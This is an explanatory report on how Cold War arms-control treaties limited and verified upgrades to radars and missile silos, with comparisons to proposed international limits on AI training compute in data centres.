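# Verifying limits on upgrades to early-warning radars and AI data centres

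## What an upgrade limit is, and the installations it has been applied to

An upgrade limit is a rule in an arms-control agreement that lets a state keep an installation but restricts how far the state may improve it. Much of the experience with such rules comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and the United States left in 2002. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, including the large radars those defences depend on. Long disputes arose over the radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England, both part of the American warning network, and at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In the 2020s some researchers began to propose similar international limits on the data centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models, but no treaty limiting that computing capacity is in force.

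### Why a treaty leaves an installation standing

An upgrade limit lets a state keep an installation that exists on the day a treaty is signed (usually called grandfathering) but freezes or caps what may be done to it afterwards. Treaties sometimes ban dangerous installations outright, but often the state that owns one already relies on it and won't sign a treaty that requires demolishing it. The other side may also want it to stay. For example, a government that can't see whether missiles are coming has more reason to fire its own early, on bad information, so each side benefits when the other has early-warning radar.

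Once an agreement has fixed the number and location of installations, the main way around it is to improve the existing ones. A second radar on a new site is hard to explain away. Faster electronics inside a twenty-year-old radar may also be a breach, but the work looks like maintenance, and some of it is. Few governments would accept a ban on replacing equipment that has worn out or parts that are no longer made, and the ABM Treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) expressly allowed "modernization and replacement" of missile defences as long as the result stayed within its other provisions. Disputes therefore shift from whether an installation exists to how capable it has become, which is much harder to settle.

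According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, both sides agreed to limit qualitative improvements to their missile defences as well as numbers. Neither could, for instance, alter an existing launcher so that it fired more than one interceptor at a time. They also worried that a state might improve its surface-to-air missiles, which are designed to shoot down aircraft, and their radars until they could hit long-range missiles as well, so the treaty barred this too. Such an upgrade would have turned a permitted air defence into a forbidden missile defence without any new site being built.

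### What the ABM Treaty was for

An ABM system tries to destroy the warheads of ballistic missiles in flight. In 1972 it consisted of interceptor missiles, the launchers that fired them, and radars that found the incoming warheads and guided the interceptors. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If one side covered its territory with interceptors, the other would doubt that its surviving missiles could get through. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the adversary would then probably build more offensive weapons to overwhelm the defence, leading to an arms race. The two governments put much the same reasoning into the treaty's preamble. Each accepted that it would stay open to retaliation in return for the other doing the same.

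The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, traces the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to 1967, when the United States proposed strict limits on ABM systems and the Soviet Union replied that any talks should also cover offensive arms. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks were under way, in 1969 and 1970, the two sides had more or less swapped positions. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on missile defence alone, while the United States insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive weapons. They signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive arms. The treaty entered into force on 3 October and allowed each side two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had put the system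 there on inactive status by 1976.

President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He argued that the world had changed and that the United States needed to develop and test defences that the treaty banned.

### Why the drafters limited radars

A nationwide missile defence needs a great many interceptors, and the ABM Treaty limited their number. It also limited large radars, because a government can build interceptors fairly quickly and store them indoors, whereas a large radar takes years to build in the open.

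In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum to US Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze and Timbie wrote that both sides had recognised this in 1972. They called large radars "the long lead time items in an ABM deployment" and said this was the motivation for the treaty's limits on radars. Lead time here means how long a state would need to build or restore a forbidden capability. A state that lacks the radars has to start a forbidden defence by building them, and the other side can notice the construction years before the defence works.

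This account calls for some caution, because Nitze and Timbie were preparing talking points for a dispute sixteen years after the treaty was signed. The argument about lead time also helped the American case for tearing down most of the Krasnoyarsk radar. But Nitze had been in the American delegation at the original talks, and the treaty's wording fits what he and Timbie wrote. Each side promised not to deploy a defence of its whole territory and also not to "provide a base" for one. The second promise makes most sense if the drafters worried about long preparations as well as finished systems.

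The treaty treated early-warning radars and ABM radars differently. An early-warning radar detects missiles thousands of kilometres away, so that a government knows an attack is under way. An ABM radar helps to guide interceptors onto the warheads, which takes far more precise tracking. Under the treaty, a radar counted as an ABM radar if a state had built and deployed it for that role, or if it belonged to a type that a state had tested in that role.

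A powerful early-warning radar already does the first part of an ABM radar's job, since it finds the warheads and can estimate where they will fall. In January 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited national defence. According to NTI, the United States acknowledged in its papers that the planned system would contravene the treaty as it stood, and the plan included letting existing early-warning radars take on ABM functions, the kind of upgrade that the treaty's drafters had tried to rule out.

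The drafters dealt with the overlap partly by restricting location. Any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the owner's national territory and face outward. A radar there can still give warning of an attack, but, as Atomic Archive explains, it does not contribute to an effective defence of places in the interior. Warheads bound for the interior fly past it and out of its view. The main American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar was that it stood deep inside Siberia. Thule and Fylingdales were outside American territory, but both sites had radars before the treaty, and the dispute there was over what the United States later replaced them with.

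It put a different kind of radar there. A dish radar has a curved reflector and usually aims by turning it, so it can follow only a few objects at a time. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with many small antenna elements, and it steers its beam by adjusting the timing of the signal at each one. The beam can jump across the sky in a tiny fraction of a second, so one radar can track many objects at once, as a missile defence must. But a radar's type did not by itself determine whether the treaty forbade it. Nitze and Timbie pointed out that the treaty's rule on where early-warning radars may stand did not mention phased arrays. They noted that every early-warning radar built since 1972 had been a large phased-array radar, but that some dish radars could give early warning too.

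### The terms of AI computing

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. An AI data centre differs mainly in its chips, called AI accelerators, which are designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training produces a model by adjusting the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to train one model together.

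The accelerators in the largest data centres can generally do both training and inference. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described their proposal that manufacturers stop making "training-capable" chips for perhaps ten years and instead make inference-only chips, which would be of no practical use for training new models. Until manufacturers build such chips in quantity, a data centre with fast enough links between its accelerators can switch between the two uses with little or no visible building work.

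FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and the total computation a job took is measured in FLOP. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, so the two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the training takes 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which is about 116 days on 1,000 chips or about 12 days on 10,000. A treaty limit on total FLOP applies to the training run and would treat both cases the same, whereas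 a limit on FLOP/s applies to the installation and would count the second as ten times the size of the first.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. People in the field call computing power "compute".

### Why some people want limits on compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to give such a system human values, that developers are not on track to find out in time, and that the result could be human extinction. They think one country stopping development alone would achieve little, and guess that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause. They conclude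 that the halt must be international and that, because the parties would not trust one another, each must be able to check the rest.

Progress in AI depends on better algorithms as well as on chips, but chips are easier to count. AI accelerators are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit training runs above a fixed number of FLOP and keep track of the chips. They acknowledge that as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model, so a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. Their plan also restricts some research for that reason.

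Many people who take the danger seriously reject the remedy. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial stake in the answer. He thinks that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He wants American legislation to slow the pace, and coordination with China on safety. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that cheating is hard to detect because AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, and that great powers are reluctant to accept any constraint on AI while they can't yet tell what advantage it will bring. Scher and colleagues themselves list drawbacks, including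 the loss of useful AI and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

Much of this disagreement depends on verification. If outsiders could reliably tell when a data centre had broken a limit, the fear of a rival secretly getting ahead would be much weaker. But the reluctance to give up an unknown advantage would probably remain even with perfect inspection.

As of early December 2026, no treaty that limits compute is in force. The nearest thing to a binding international AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that the convention needed five ratifications and had one, from the European Union.

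The United States and China have held talks on AI but have not agreed on any limit. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to War on the Rocks, the channel and the accompanying dialogue have no means of verification or enforcement and are not arms control. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

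The proposals under debate in Washington are domestic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) discusses Amodei's plan alongside a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligent AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Rob Wiblin considers America's bargaining position "if it ever does want to push for an AI treaty with China".

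### From writing a limit to closing a site

Over thirty years, the two governments learned what a limit on radar upgrades involves. They had to write the limit in units that both could measure, watch each other's sites from outside, mostly by satellite, and take their complaints to a commission that met in private. When the United States rebuilt Thule and Fylingdales, they argued over whether a rebuilt site keeps the legal standing of the old one. New computers inside an old radar were harder to judge, because the building looked the same as before. After the Soviet Union agreed to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar, someone had to decide how much of the site could stay and what it could become. Anyone who drafts a limit on compute will face the same problems, starting with the choice of unit.

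## Writing a limit on upgrades: what treaties measured

The negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty had no single measure of how good a radar was, so they wrote several rules restricting where a radar could stand, how powerful it could be and what its owner could use it for. Some of these rules are in the treaty's articles and others are in a side document, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A state could improve a radar considerably without breaking any of them.

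### Location and direction

Article VI(b) requires new early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of the owner's territory, facing outward. It applies only to radars deployed "in the future", so existing ones could stay where they were. The article gives no cut-off date, but the two delegations had agreed to take no prohibited action between signature and entry into force, so in practice the rule applied from signature on 26 May 1972.

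This rule was the easiest to check. A satellite photograph shows where a radar is and, because a phased-array radar has fixed faces, which way it points.

But the rule did not limit a radar's quality. An owner could make a coastal radar ten times as powerful and still comply, because it would still stand on the periphery and face outward. The drafters also didn't define "periphery" by a distance in kilometres, or explain whether a radar rebuilt on its old site counted as one deployed "in the future", which became the dispute over Thule and Fylingdales. And because the article applied only to early-warning radars, an owner could try to escape it by claiming that an inland radar had another purpose, as the Soviet Union did when it described the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station.

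The drafters were stricter about where ABM radars could stand. A state could put them around its capital only within a 150 km radius, in at most six complexes, each no more than 3 km across. Article III(a) does not limit the number or power of the radars inside those complexes. Presumably the drafters accepted this because the same article allowed only a hundred interceptors around the capital, however good the radars were.

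### Power and antenna size

Agreed Statement F bans any phased-array radar with a "potential" above three million, with some exceptions. Potential is the mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres, which engineers call the power-aperture product.

The product is a sensible measure of how far a radar can search. Mean power determines how much energy the radar sends out each second, and antenna area determines how much of the returning echo it collects. The signal spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. For the same target, the same patch of sky, the same search time and equally good receivers, the range R therefore grows only with the fourth root of power P times area A:

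R ∝ (P × A)^(1/4)

A radar needs sixteen times the product to see twice as far.

The figure of three million came from an American radar. Article III(b) allowed each side two large phased-array ABM radars at a missile field, comparable to those "operational or under construction" at such a field in 1972. Only the United States was building any. In Agreed Statement B, both sides declared that the smaller of the two radars would count as three million "for purposes of the Treaty". Because they had agreed on this figure, nobody had to measure the American radar later to find out what the limit was.

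Early-warning radars turned out to be far above this figure. The US Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* (2000) gives the power and dimensions of the American ones. The United States built the PAVE PAWS type on its own coasts from 1976 and put the larger type at Thule and Fylingdales in the 1980s and early 1990s. The area of a circular face is π times the square of half its diameter.

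| Radar type | Mean power per face | Diameter | Area | Power × area | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAVE PAWS | 150,000 W | 22.1 m | 384 m² | 58 million | 19 |
| Thule and Fylingdales | 255,000 W | 25.6 m | 515 m² | 131 million | 44 |

This calculation assumes that the whole face counts as antenna area, but Agreed Statement F does not specify whether it does. The Congressional Research Service lists 2,677 antenna elements but only 1,792 transmit-receive modules on each PAVE PAWS face, and 3,584 elements but 2,560 modules on each face of the larger type. Counting only the share of the face with modules behind it gives about 39 million for PAVE PAWS and 94 million for the larger type, or 13 and 31 times the threshold. Each radar also has two or three faces, so a count for the whole building would be higher. Both types are well over the threshold of three million on any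 of these readings.

They were legal anyway, because Agreed Statement F exempts radars that Article VI allows, meaning early-warning radars on the periphery. The threshold therefore never capped an early-warning radar. If the United States had doubled the power of the radar at Thule, the radar would have gone from 44 to 88 times the threshold with no change in its status under Agreed Statement F. The statement also exempts radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, radars that track objects in space, and radars used as national technical means (NTM), a state's own ways of checking a treaty from outside the other's territory.

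The number did oblige the owner of any large phased-array radar to name a permitted purpose for it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints a State Department report with two examples. In 1975 the Soviet Union suggested that a new American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, was an ABM radar in a forbidden place. According to the report, the radar was for verification, space tracking and early warning, and the department believed that its explanations had removed the concern. In October 1978 the Soviet Union complained that the PAVE PAWS radars, together with other large American radars, could give the United States the base for a nationwide defence. The Americans replied that they were early-warning radars replacing obsolete ones, and supplied technical details. The Soviet side "took note". This is the American government's account of its own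 conduct, so it can't show that Moscow was satisfied. (The department also misprinted the unit in Agreed Statement F as square miles, which would raise the threshold about 2.6 million times.)

The figure did work as an ordinary cut-off for instrumentation radars, which take measurements during weapons tests. According to *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), the two sides understood that phased-array instrumentation radars above three million could be located only at ABM test ranges. Smaller ones could also be located where test missiles came down, or anywhere if they took no measurements on strategic missiles.

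Analysts checking the product from outside can measure the antenna on a photograph, but they have to estimate the power, for instance from intercepted signals. This hardly matters for radars 19 or 44 times over the threshold, since an estimate that is wrong by half still puts them above it. A radar close to three million would be much harder to classify, and anyone setting a threshold in FLOP would face the same difficulty with data centres near it.

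Agreed Statement F also doesn't apply to dish radars of any size. For phased arrays, the product measures how far a radar can search, but it is a poor measure of how precisely the radar can track a warhead or tell it from a decoy. Those abilities depend more on frequency, bandwidth and computing. The upgrade the United States planned in 2000 would have improved tracking with the same antennas and power.

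### What the radar does

In Article VI(a), each side promised not to give radars other than ABM radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The promise about capabilities covers nearly every upgrade that matters, including new software, but it is very hard to check because outsiders can't see a radar's unused capabilities. The promise about testing covers less, but the other side can watch for tests, which involve launching a target, switching on the radar and usually firing an interceptor, all at a known test range.

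In July 1970, the American delegation argued that the Soviet early-warning radars known as Hen House had "significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. It declared that it would regard any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles around them as inconsistent with an agreement. Missile batteries around a radar are much easier to see than the radar's tracking accuracy. But the statement was unilateral, and the negotiators did not put it into the treaty.

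The definition of "tested in an ABM mode" also began as a unilateral American statement, in April 1972. Under it, a radar had been tested in an ABM mode if it took measurements on a target re-entering the atmosphere like a strategic warhead, or in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range.

The two governments agreed on a definition only in November 1978. They negotiated it in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the US-Soviet body that dealt with compliance questions. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, an ABM radar has been tested in an ABM mode if, since 26 May 1972, it has done one of the following:

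- tracked a strategic ballistic missile, or part of one, in flight and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit
- tracked and guided an ABM interceptor
- tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was itself guiding an interceptor

This definition was narrower than the American reading of 1972. A radar did not meet it merely by taking measurements on a re-entering warhead with no interceptor in the air. In exchange, the United States got a text that the Soviet Union had also accepted. The text was broad in one respect. Once a state had tested one radar, it could not deploy others of the same type outside the permitted areas for any function.

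The definition exempts early-warning radars entirely, along with radars for space tracking and verification. Early-warning radars track strategic missiles as part of their normal work, so without the exemption, a distant test launch could make every warning radar that followed it count as an ABM radar. Buchheim, the American commissioner, added that a missile merely passing through the view of some other radar would not count as being tracked.

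The exemption creates a problem if a state connects an early-warning radar to its interceptors and tests them together. Read literally, the term "tested in an ABM mode" can't apply to that radar, so the state has broken no rule. But the same paragraph requires the parties to take account of the promise about capabilities, and feeding data to an interceptor looks like such a capability. The Congressional Research Service took the stricter view that radars outside the permitted ABM area may not supply tracking and intercept data to the defence's command network, or take part in tests with its other components. This view seems right to the extent that, under the literal one, Article VI(a) would barely restrict early-warning radars.

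Air defence raised a similar worry. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate committee that the United States had raised eight compliance questions with the Soviet Union. One of the four he considered most important was the possible ABM testing of a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. In the 1978 statement both sides promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time at the same test range, and not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to take measurements on strategic missiles. The ban on simultaneous tests is easier to check than the general definition, because an observer only has to notice that both kinds of equipment were running at once.

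### Permission to modernise

Article VII of the ABM Treaty permits modernisation and replacement, but only for ABM systems and their components. No article mentions the modernisation of early-warning radars. Even with Article VII, the two sides needed further procedures for replacing components, and they signed these in October 1976.

Someone who objected to a new early-warning radar could argue that the drafters deliberately permitted replacement only for ABM components, so a replacement early-warning radar would be a new radar subject to Article VI(b). The owner could answer that a state may do whatever a treaty doesn't prohibit. It would also be odd if a state could modernise the radars that guide interceptors but not the ones that only give warning. The owner's case makes more sense, but the wording doesn't settle the matter. The negotiators spelled out in Agreed Statement A that each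 side could keep the older, non-phased-array ABM radars already working around its capital, but for early-warning radars they wrote only "in the future".

A permission of this kind gives an observer nothing to measure. It mainly affects who has to justify the work. Under Article VII, the owner of an ABM radar can replace it unless the other side can point to another provision that the new radar breaks. For example, the two large radars at a missile field still had to be "comparable in potential" to the originals, though nobody defined "comparable". The owner of an early-warning radar, by contrast, must first argue that it may replace the radar at all.

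### Percentage limits on missiles

The two governments tried percentages in their agreements on offensive missiles. The *Interim Agreement* on strategic offensive arms, signed on the same day in 1972 as the ABM Treaty as part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A launcher was usually a silo, an underground shaft that holds one missile. Graybeal told the Senate committee that American negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966, because satellites and other NTM could monitor launchers more easily.

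The agreement allowed modernisation as long as the dimensions of silos were not "significantly increased". On the day of signature, the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that "significantly" meant no more than "10-15 percent", and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, agreed. A range is a strange limit, because it leaves open whether a 12% increase is a breach. The limit also applied to dimensions rather than volume. Making a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper increases its volume by 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

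Their next agreement, SALT II, dealt with most of this. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) limits the increase in a silo's internal volume to 32%, whether the owner widens the silo, deepens it or does both. The text doesn't explain the figure, but a silo's volume grows by almost exactly that much when its diameter grows by 15% and its depth stays the same (1.15² = 1.3225). The treaty measures the increase from the silo's "original" volume, defined as its volume on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later. Without a fixed date, a state could enlarge a silo by the permitted amount, treat the result as the new original and enlarge it again.

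Checking the rule required a clear view into the silo during the work. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a Soviet test silo under conversion, and objected that it could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. The Soviet Union replied that the provisions did not apply to this work, but later removed the net.

A limit on silos is only an indirect limit on the missiles inside them. The American side worried mostly about throw-weight, the weight of the warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry, because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones but had no agreed definition of "heavy". On the day of signature, the American delegation recorded its regret about this and declared that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly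 greater" than that of the largest existing light one. The Soviet Union had not accepted this definition, so it did not break any agreed definition when it began to replace its SS-11, a light missile, with the considerably larger SS-19 in the mid-1970s. Washington still complained in the SCC, and Graybeal ranked the SS-19 with the SA-5 radar among his four most important questions.

*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Soviet negotiators deliberately left terms undefined to protect missiles they were already developing or about to test. The timing of the SS-19 fits that argument. But the United States signed knowing that the definition was missing, presumably because it preferred an incomplete freeze to none.

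The larger missiles fed an argument in Washington over Soviet throw-weight. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), that argument grew into a fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles. Podvig argues that the 90% figure was a poor measure of deterrence, because American submarines and bombers could still have devastated the Soviet economy.

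SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM deployed when the treaty was signed. The accompanying statements identify the SS-19, the missile at the centre of the dispute, as that benchmark.

SALT II also contained a test for when an improved missile became a new one. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as new if it differed from those flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Because designs change during testing, the measurements of the one permitted new type became fixed only after its 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. The ABM Treaty had no such test for radars, and one would have been useful when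 the United States rebuilt its early-warning radars.

The United States never ratified SALT II, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government said it would comply as long as the other did. The 5% rule still led to a dispute. A list of alleged Soviet violations in CIA files includes the testing of two new types of ICBM, the SS-24 and the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviet Union maintained that the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. President Ronald Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment to observe the treaty, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

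A 5% difference in throw-weight isn't visible in a photograph, so analysts estimated throw-weight largely from telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. SALT II therefore prohibited each side from deliberately withholding telemetry when doing so would impede verification. The same list includes an allegation that the Soviet Union was encrypting 95 to 100% of the telemetry from several of its missiles, including the SS-25.

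## Watching an installation from outside: national technical means

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. According to Sidney Graybeal's testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Soviet Union refused, saying that a freeze would need extensive inspections on its soil. Graybeal suspected that it also disliked negotiating from a weaker position. Under the 1972 agreements, each side checked the other with its own national technical means (NTM) instead of inspectors, and Graybeal credited improvements in American monitoring with making this possible. The agreements do not list what counts as NTM, and the United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

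### What each method detects

A camera satellite records the shape and position of a structure. Analysts know the satellite's altitude and optics, so they can measure the structure in the image, and they can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow. For a large radar, this is enough to work out the antenna area and the direction of each face. Cameras fail at night and under cloud, and they can't see through a roof. For most of the 1970s, American satellites dropped their film to earth in capsules, so a picture could be weeks old before an analyst saw it.

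Infrared sensors, which detect heat, are best at spotting missile exhaust, but they can also show that a building is warm, which suggests that the equipment inside is running. Analysts still have to work out where the heat comes from. In 1975 press reports claimed that Soviet lasers had "blinded" American satellites, which would have been a serious breach. The State Department concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

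An imaging radar satellite sends out radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works through cloud and darkness. The United States is generally thought to have launched its first operational one in 1988, too late to be used in the disputes of the 1970s.

A ground radar must transmit to work, and a receiver on an aircraft, ship or satellite can record the signal. The signal's frequency and pulse pattern help to identify the type of radar. Its strength gives a rough estimate of the radar's power, the factor in the power-aperture product that can't be measured from a photograph. Recordings also show when the radar is switched on. In 1973 and 1974, American analysts came to believe that the radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft system had tracked long-range missiles during test flights. The published accounts don't explain how they knew, but photographs of the antenna could hardly have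 been enough. When American analysts noticed the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, it was unfinished and not yet transmitting, so they had to judge it by its shape, position and direction.

Telemetry comes from the missile itself, and the other side can pick up the signal too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) puts the usual number of separate channels at 40 to 60, covering things like acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. Analysts learn most by combining channels. A rocket's thrust is the fuel it burns per second times the speed of the exhaust, and dividing thrust by acceleration gives mass:

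mass = (fuel burned per second × exhaust speed) / acceleration

Suppose a missile's last stage burns 50 kg of fuel a second and the exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres per second, producing a thrust of 150,000 newtons. If the instrument on board shows an acceleration of 30 m/s² just before the engine stops, the missile's mass at that moment is 5,000 kg. If the empty stage accounts for 1,400 kg of this, the remaining 3,600 kg is roughly the throw-weight. These numbers are illustrative, and analysts have to estimate the exhaust speed and the mass of the empty stage. If the tester encrypts the acceleration channel, analysts have to rely on tracking the missile by radar, which is less precise.

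### One observation, from photograph to query

Analysts compare pictures of the same place over months, looking for changes from a baseline, because a single photograph rarely shows that anyone has broken a treaty. For missile silos, the baseline was the Interim Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July of that year. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a new design at a number of its launch sites, which would have broken the agreement if the silos were for missiles.

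The intelligence agencies were responsible for monitoring. They reported what was there and how sure they were, but did not decide whether it was a violation. A group from several departments studied the evidence and made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to ask the Soviet Union about it. The United States first raised compliance questions in early 1975, at a special SCC session it had requested.

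The Soviet side replied that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. The two sides kept discussing them through 1975 and 1976 while American analysts collected more evidence. Early in 1977, about four years after the first sighting, the United States was satisfied that the Soviet Union was using the silos as control posts and closed the matter. Some American critics still listed the silos as a violation because their layout was too similar to that of a missile silo.

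### What the law protected

Article XII of the ABM Treaty is the legal basis for this monitoring. Each side uses its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law" and may not interfere with the other's. Neither may use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", though neither side has to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats these rules for offensive missiles.

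The ban on interference made it unlawful to attack or blind a satellite that was being used to check compliance with the treaty, although a state could still develop anti-satellite weapons. The ban on concealment applied only when the concealment was deliberate and impeded checks on some provision. Neither side had to help the other see anything, and a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Because the concealment had to be deliberate, a government that complained had to argue about the other side's motives. It also had to explain, at least roughly, what it had been unable to see, which could reveal how its satellites and listening posts worked.

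Graybeal thought the vagueness was wise. He argued that a precise list of forbidden measures would invite the other side to design around it, whereas general language left more room to challenge whatever was found. The United States did raise a challenge when it saw concealment around Soviet missile programmes increase substantially during 1974. It complained that the concealment had not yet prevented verification but might if the pattern continued. By early 1975, analysts no longer saw the pattern expanding.

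### The shelters over the Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union had its own complaint about concealment, which Graybeal called the only "real and legitimate" one that Moscow raised. From 1962 to 1972 the United States put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos during construction and modernisation, to keep the weather out. In 1973, when it began to modernise the silos and harden them against attack, it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve silos had one at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

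The Soviet side argued that using the shelters was deliberate concealment under Article V and should stop. The Americans answered that the shelters were there only to protect against the weather, and so were not deliberate concealment.

The United States was probably not trying to evade the agreement, since it had used shelters for a decade before the agreement existed. But the exemption for "current" practices did little to justify the new shelters. Those in use in May 1972 covered at most 700 square feet, and the new ones were almost four times that size. They also hid the silos during the work, which was the best time to check that the United States was not enlarging them beyond the agreed limit.

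In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its own by almost half. The Soviet Union said that they still got in the way. The United States replied that it had done enough. (In the same months it was objecting to the Soviet net over a test silo.)

The argument over the shelters resumed in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations. The treaty was going to limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which Minuteman III had and Minuteman II did not. The Soviet side complained that it had trouble telling the two kinds of launcher apart, and that the shelters made this worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, without conceding that they had been unlawful. The two sides then agreed in SALT II that neither would put shelters over ICBM silos if the shelters impeded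 verification.

### Encrypted telemetry

The argument over telemetry was harder to end because photographs could not show the problem. On 29 July and 21 December 1978, the Soviet Union tested its SS-18 missile and encrypted much of the telemetry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was the first time the Soviets had encrypted measurements that would help the United States work out throw-weight, which SALT II was about to limit.

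The CIA wanted a complete ban on encrypting missile telemetry. Many of the American negotiators preferred a looser rule, and President Jimmy Carter decided against a complete ban, which would have restricted American tests as well. The United States had itself encrypted telemetry from some missiles, including a single-warhead ICBM. It had also recovered data in capsules, which left no transmission to intercept. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using verification to obtain military secrets.

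The compromise let each side encrypt, except "whenever such denial impedes verification". The US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, tried to clarify this with a note saying that SALT should ban any encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21". The Soviet ambassador accepted the note, but his government would not directly acknowledge that similar encryption would break the treaty in future. The staff report that accompanied the treaty admitted that the two sides had not agreed on criteria for deciding when encryption impeded verification.

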